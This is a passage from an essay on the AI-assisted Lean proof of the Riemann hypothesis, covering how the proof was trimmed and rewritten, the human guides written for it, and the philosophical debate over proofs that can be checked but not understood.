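An early attempt to reduce the library, a project called rh-trim, used software to remove everything the final theorems did not depend on. This cut the library by only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Its developers also found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of them from established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet include.

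Trimming fails to remove a detour from a proof, because each step of the detour depends on the one before. Suppose one file doubles a number and a distant file halves it again. The final theorem uses both files, so the software keeps them, although someone who saw the two steps side by side could delete both.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, did something like this. They expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and packed the result into new definitions. They also replaced some sections with different mathematics. On 25 November they published two versions, which passed independent checks:

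| Version | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 15 million | 17.4 million | 21 years |
| Readable rewrite | About 300,000 | 477,000 | 104 days |
| Compact rewrite | About 76,000 | 113,000 | 26 days |

The reading times are illustrative and assume ten seconds for each line of code, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. The "99.56 per cent" reduction in some headlines compares all the lines in the original with only the lines of code in the compact version. Counting both versions the same way still gives a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

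Sernau's team made the version for human readers about four times as long as the compact one, with more documentation and a clearer structure. Dense code may take much longer than ten seconds a line to read, so the compact version might not be faster to read. No mathematician had read either version through when the team released them.

Mathematicians compare a formal proof with a human one using the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The human proof usually comes first, but here there was none, so the formal proof's length of 17.4 million lines was little guide to how long the argument had to be.

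### Putting the proof into words

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began a guide to the proof almost immediately, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long, and one central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. He later set out the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz reports that one central idea is to build mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large.

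A simple example shows why that combination is useful. If a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999, it must be zero. The real argument is far more complicated and yields estimates connected with the exponent 1/2, but the example gives readers some idea of what the argument's methods are for.

A project called rh-lean-roadmap later published a longer account of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155. Root.cz notes that AI did much of the work on these texts and that nobody had yet reviewed them fully and independently. Lean can't check their English sentences. A mistake there would not affect the theorem, but it could mislead readers about why the proof works, and fluent writing would make it hard to notice.

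On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT. It proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows from a certain upper bound on a weighted sum over primes. The sum uses samples taken only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. It weights the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, which is close to the gap before the next fourth power. At 100⁴ the weight is 4,000,000 and the gap is 4,060,401, so each sample roughly stands for the numbers skipped after it.

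Holtz's condition is that the total stays below a bound of order

T^(2 + ε), for every ε > 0

where T sets how far the sampling goes. A zero off the critical line would produce waves too high for this bound, so if the bound holds, no such zero exists. A mathematician can follow that reasoning in an afternoon. But the note does not prove that the bound holds. For that, MeteoWeb explains, it relies on the full Lean proof, where most of the difficult number theory is, including a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

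A six-page note can therefore explain why the final step works while the reader has to take the hardest part on trust. This is a sensible way to divide up a huge proof, and it would mislead readers only if they took the note for the whole explanation.

### What a shorter proof leaves unexplained

A machine's behaviour can be hard to follow because it is too long, uses unfamiliar concepts, or weighs familiar ones in an unfamiliar way. Shortening it directly addresses the first problem. A person could work through 76,000 lines in a few months, but 15 million would take most of a career.

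Length was only part of the problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had 166 pages, which is long but not unusual in modern mathematics, and experts still called it unreadable. They wanted to know which steps mattered. Shortening a proof doesn't show this and may make it harder to see, because a compact proof leaves out remarks such as that an obvious approach fails or that a strange definition is there to avoid a particular obstacle.

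Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. People normally acquire it over months of failed attempts, and some of it gets into what they write. An AI may have made as many failed attempts, but the finished Lean file contains none of them.

Unfamiliar concepts need a different remedy. Shapiro's chess rules became readable when an expert named their parts, and a mathematician reading the Riemann proof may also have to decide which constructions to name. The rewriting could help if its new definitions match ideas that people can use, but they may not if Claude chose them only to save lines.

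An earlier result suggests that the main obstacle to following a machine's work can be the unfamiliar way it weighs ideas. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many of its ideas, and said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with them but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to combine them. Schut and colleagues made a similar point about AlphaZero's chess. Within weeks of the proof's release, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument of OpenAI's 49-page paper in half a page.

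Half a page was enough because Radziwiłł already knew the field. A first-year student might need several years of courses before the same half page explained anything. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof used something completely different, so it may be harder to summarise. But Tao thought the proof drew on the full power of modern work in the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures linking number theory with other subjects. People created that theory, even if few of them know all the parts the proof uses.

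### Why certainty is not enough

Philosophers took up this question after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The proof reduced the problem to a large number of cases, which the computer checked.

In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians were willing to call a proof. He thought a proof should be convincing, possible to formalise, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so mathematicians who accepted it were relying on evidence that the machine had worked properly, much as a chemist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the proof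 had introduced experiment into mathematics.

Paul Teller replied the following year that surveyability is only a way of finding out whether something is a proof, so people lose nothing essential if they find another reliable way. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that long hand calculations also depend on facts about the world, such as whether the person was paying attention. These replies seem right about certainty, and have become stronger with time. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for that one proof, while the Lean kernel is small, public and available in several independent versions.

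A proof that can be checked but not followed does not tell a person why the theorem is true. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubt about the result. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his view that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

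Humans can also produce theorems that few people understand, as Thurston did early in his career. He proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He later wrote that people began to leave the field, partly because his papers were hard to learn from and they expected him to solve everything worth solving. In his next subject he addressed this by spending more time teaching others how he thought. He published fewer results himself, and many more people contributed.

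The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether the result is justified. He calls it essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. The Riemann library is epistemically opaque to everyone who has looked at it, apparently including its author. It is much harder to show that the library is essentially opaque, because a person could in principle remove the opacity by spending a few months reading the compact version.

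Humphreys's definition also allows for a group that knows more than any of its members. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole, and he thinks that is fine. That works for checking the result, but finding a new connection between two parts is easier if somebody understands both.

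Mathematicians can also use a result before anyone understands it. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, describes a number theorist whose work became easier because OpenAI had announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and others still had to check it. Mathematicians can use a theorem like this for years, but he cannot yet use the proof's method, which is often more valuable than the result.

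### Whether some results have no short explanation

There is a precise sense in which some theorems have no short proof. Take any fixed set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of each provable statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof might be. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To decide whether a statement is provable, a program could calculate the limit and try every possible proof up to that length.
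2. If one of them worked, the statement would be provable. If none did, it would not.
3. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement.
4. So no such limit exists, and some short statements have proofs that are fantastically long compared with the statements themselves.

This is certain, but it does not identify which statements have very long proofs. They could be artificial sentences that nobody would want to prove. Kurt Gödel also pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, so a proof may be long only because its axioms are weak.

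The length of a proof is also a poor measure of the length of an explanation. For example, the four steps for building an endgame table, together with the rules of chess, determine all 121 million entries, so in one sense the table has an explanation that fits on a page. But a player can't use that page at the board, because carrying out the steps takes a computer. When people say that two bishops against a knight has no short explanation, they mean that it has no short method inside Michie's human window. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but the experience of Roycroft and others makes an easy one less likely.

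By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. A person with enough paper can carry out any calculation a computer can, and people can invent new concepts, languages and instruments. On this view, people and machines differ only in speed and memory, and tools can make up for both.

The weak point is what "given time and tools" includes. Working through a 517-move win by hand, with every alternative, would take a person many lifetimes. If a computer does the work, the person still has a correct result and no plan. Someone could also carry out every step without seeing what the steps achieve. Deutsch can reply that a good explanation would reveal the plan. That may be true, but he has to assume that every result has such an explanation, which is the point in dispute.

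Mathematicians have had mixed success in simplifying such proofs. A team in the 1990s reduced the main list in the proof of the four-colour theorem to 633 configurations, and others formally verified the whole proof in 2005. But after half a century of attention, it still depends on a computer working through the cases. There may be no simpler explanation of why four colours are enough than that every case works out. The quasi-Riemann proof, however, shrank to half a page within weeks.

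It is too early to say which of these the Riemann proof will resemble. The first rewrite removed more than 99 per cent of the code in five days, so most of the original length came from how Claude and Alpöge had built it. In WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said that a joint effort might produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. Absorbing it would be hard work, but mathematicians have learned theories of that size before by splitting them up and teaching them in courses.

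A mathematician has already caught up with a machine in one small case. In August Anthropic published a result that Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read Claude's paper but gave up after two hours because it was too complicated and, in his words, "wasn't human". Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that he then reached the same result by a different, more intuitive route and went on to prove more than Claude had.
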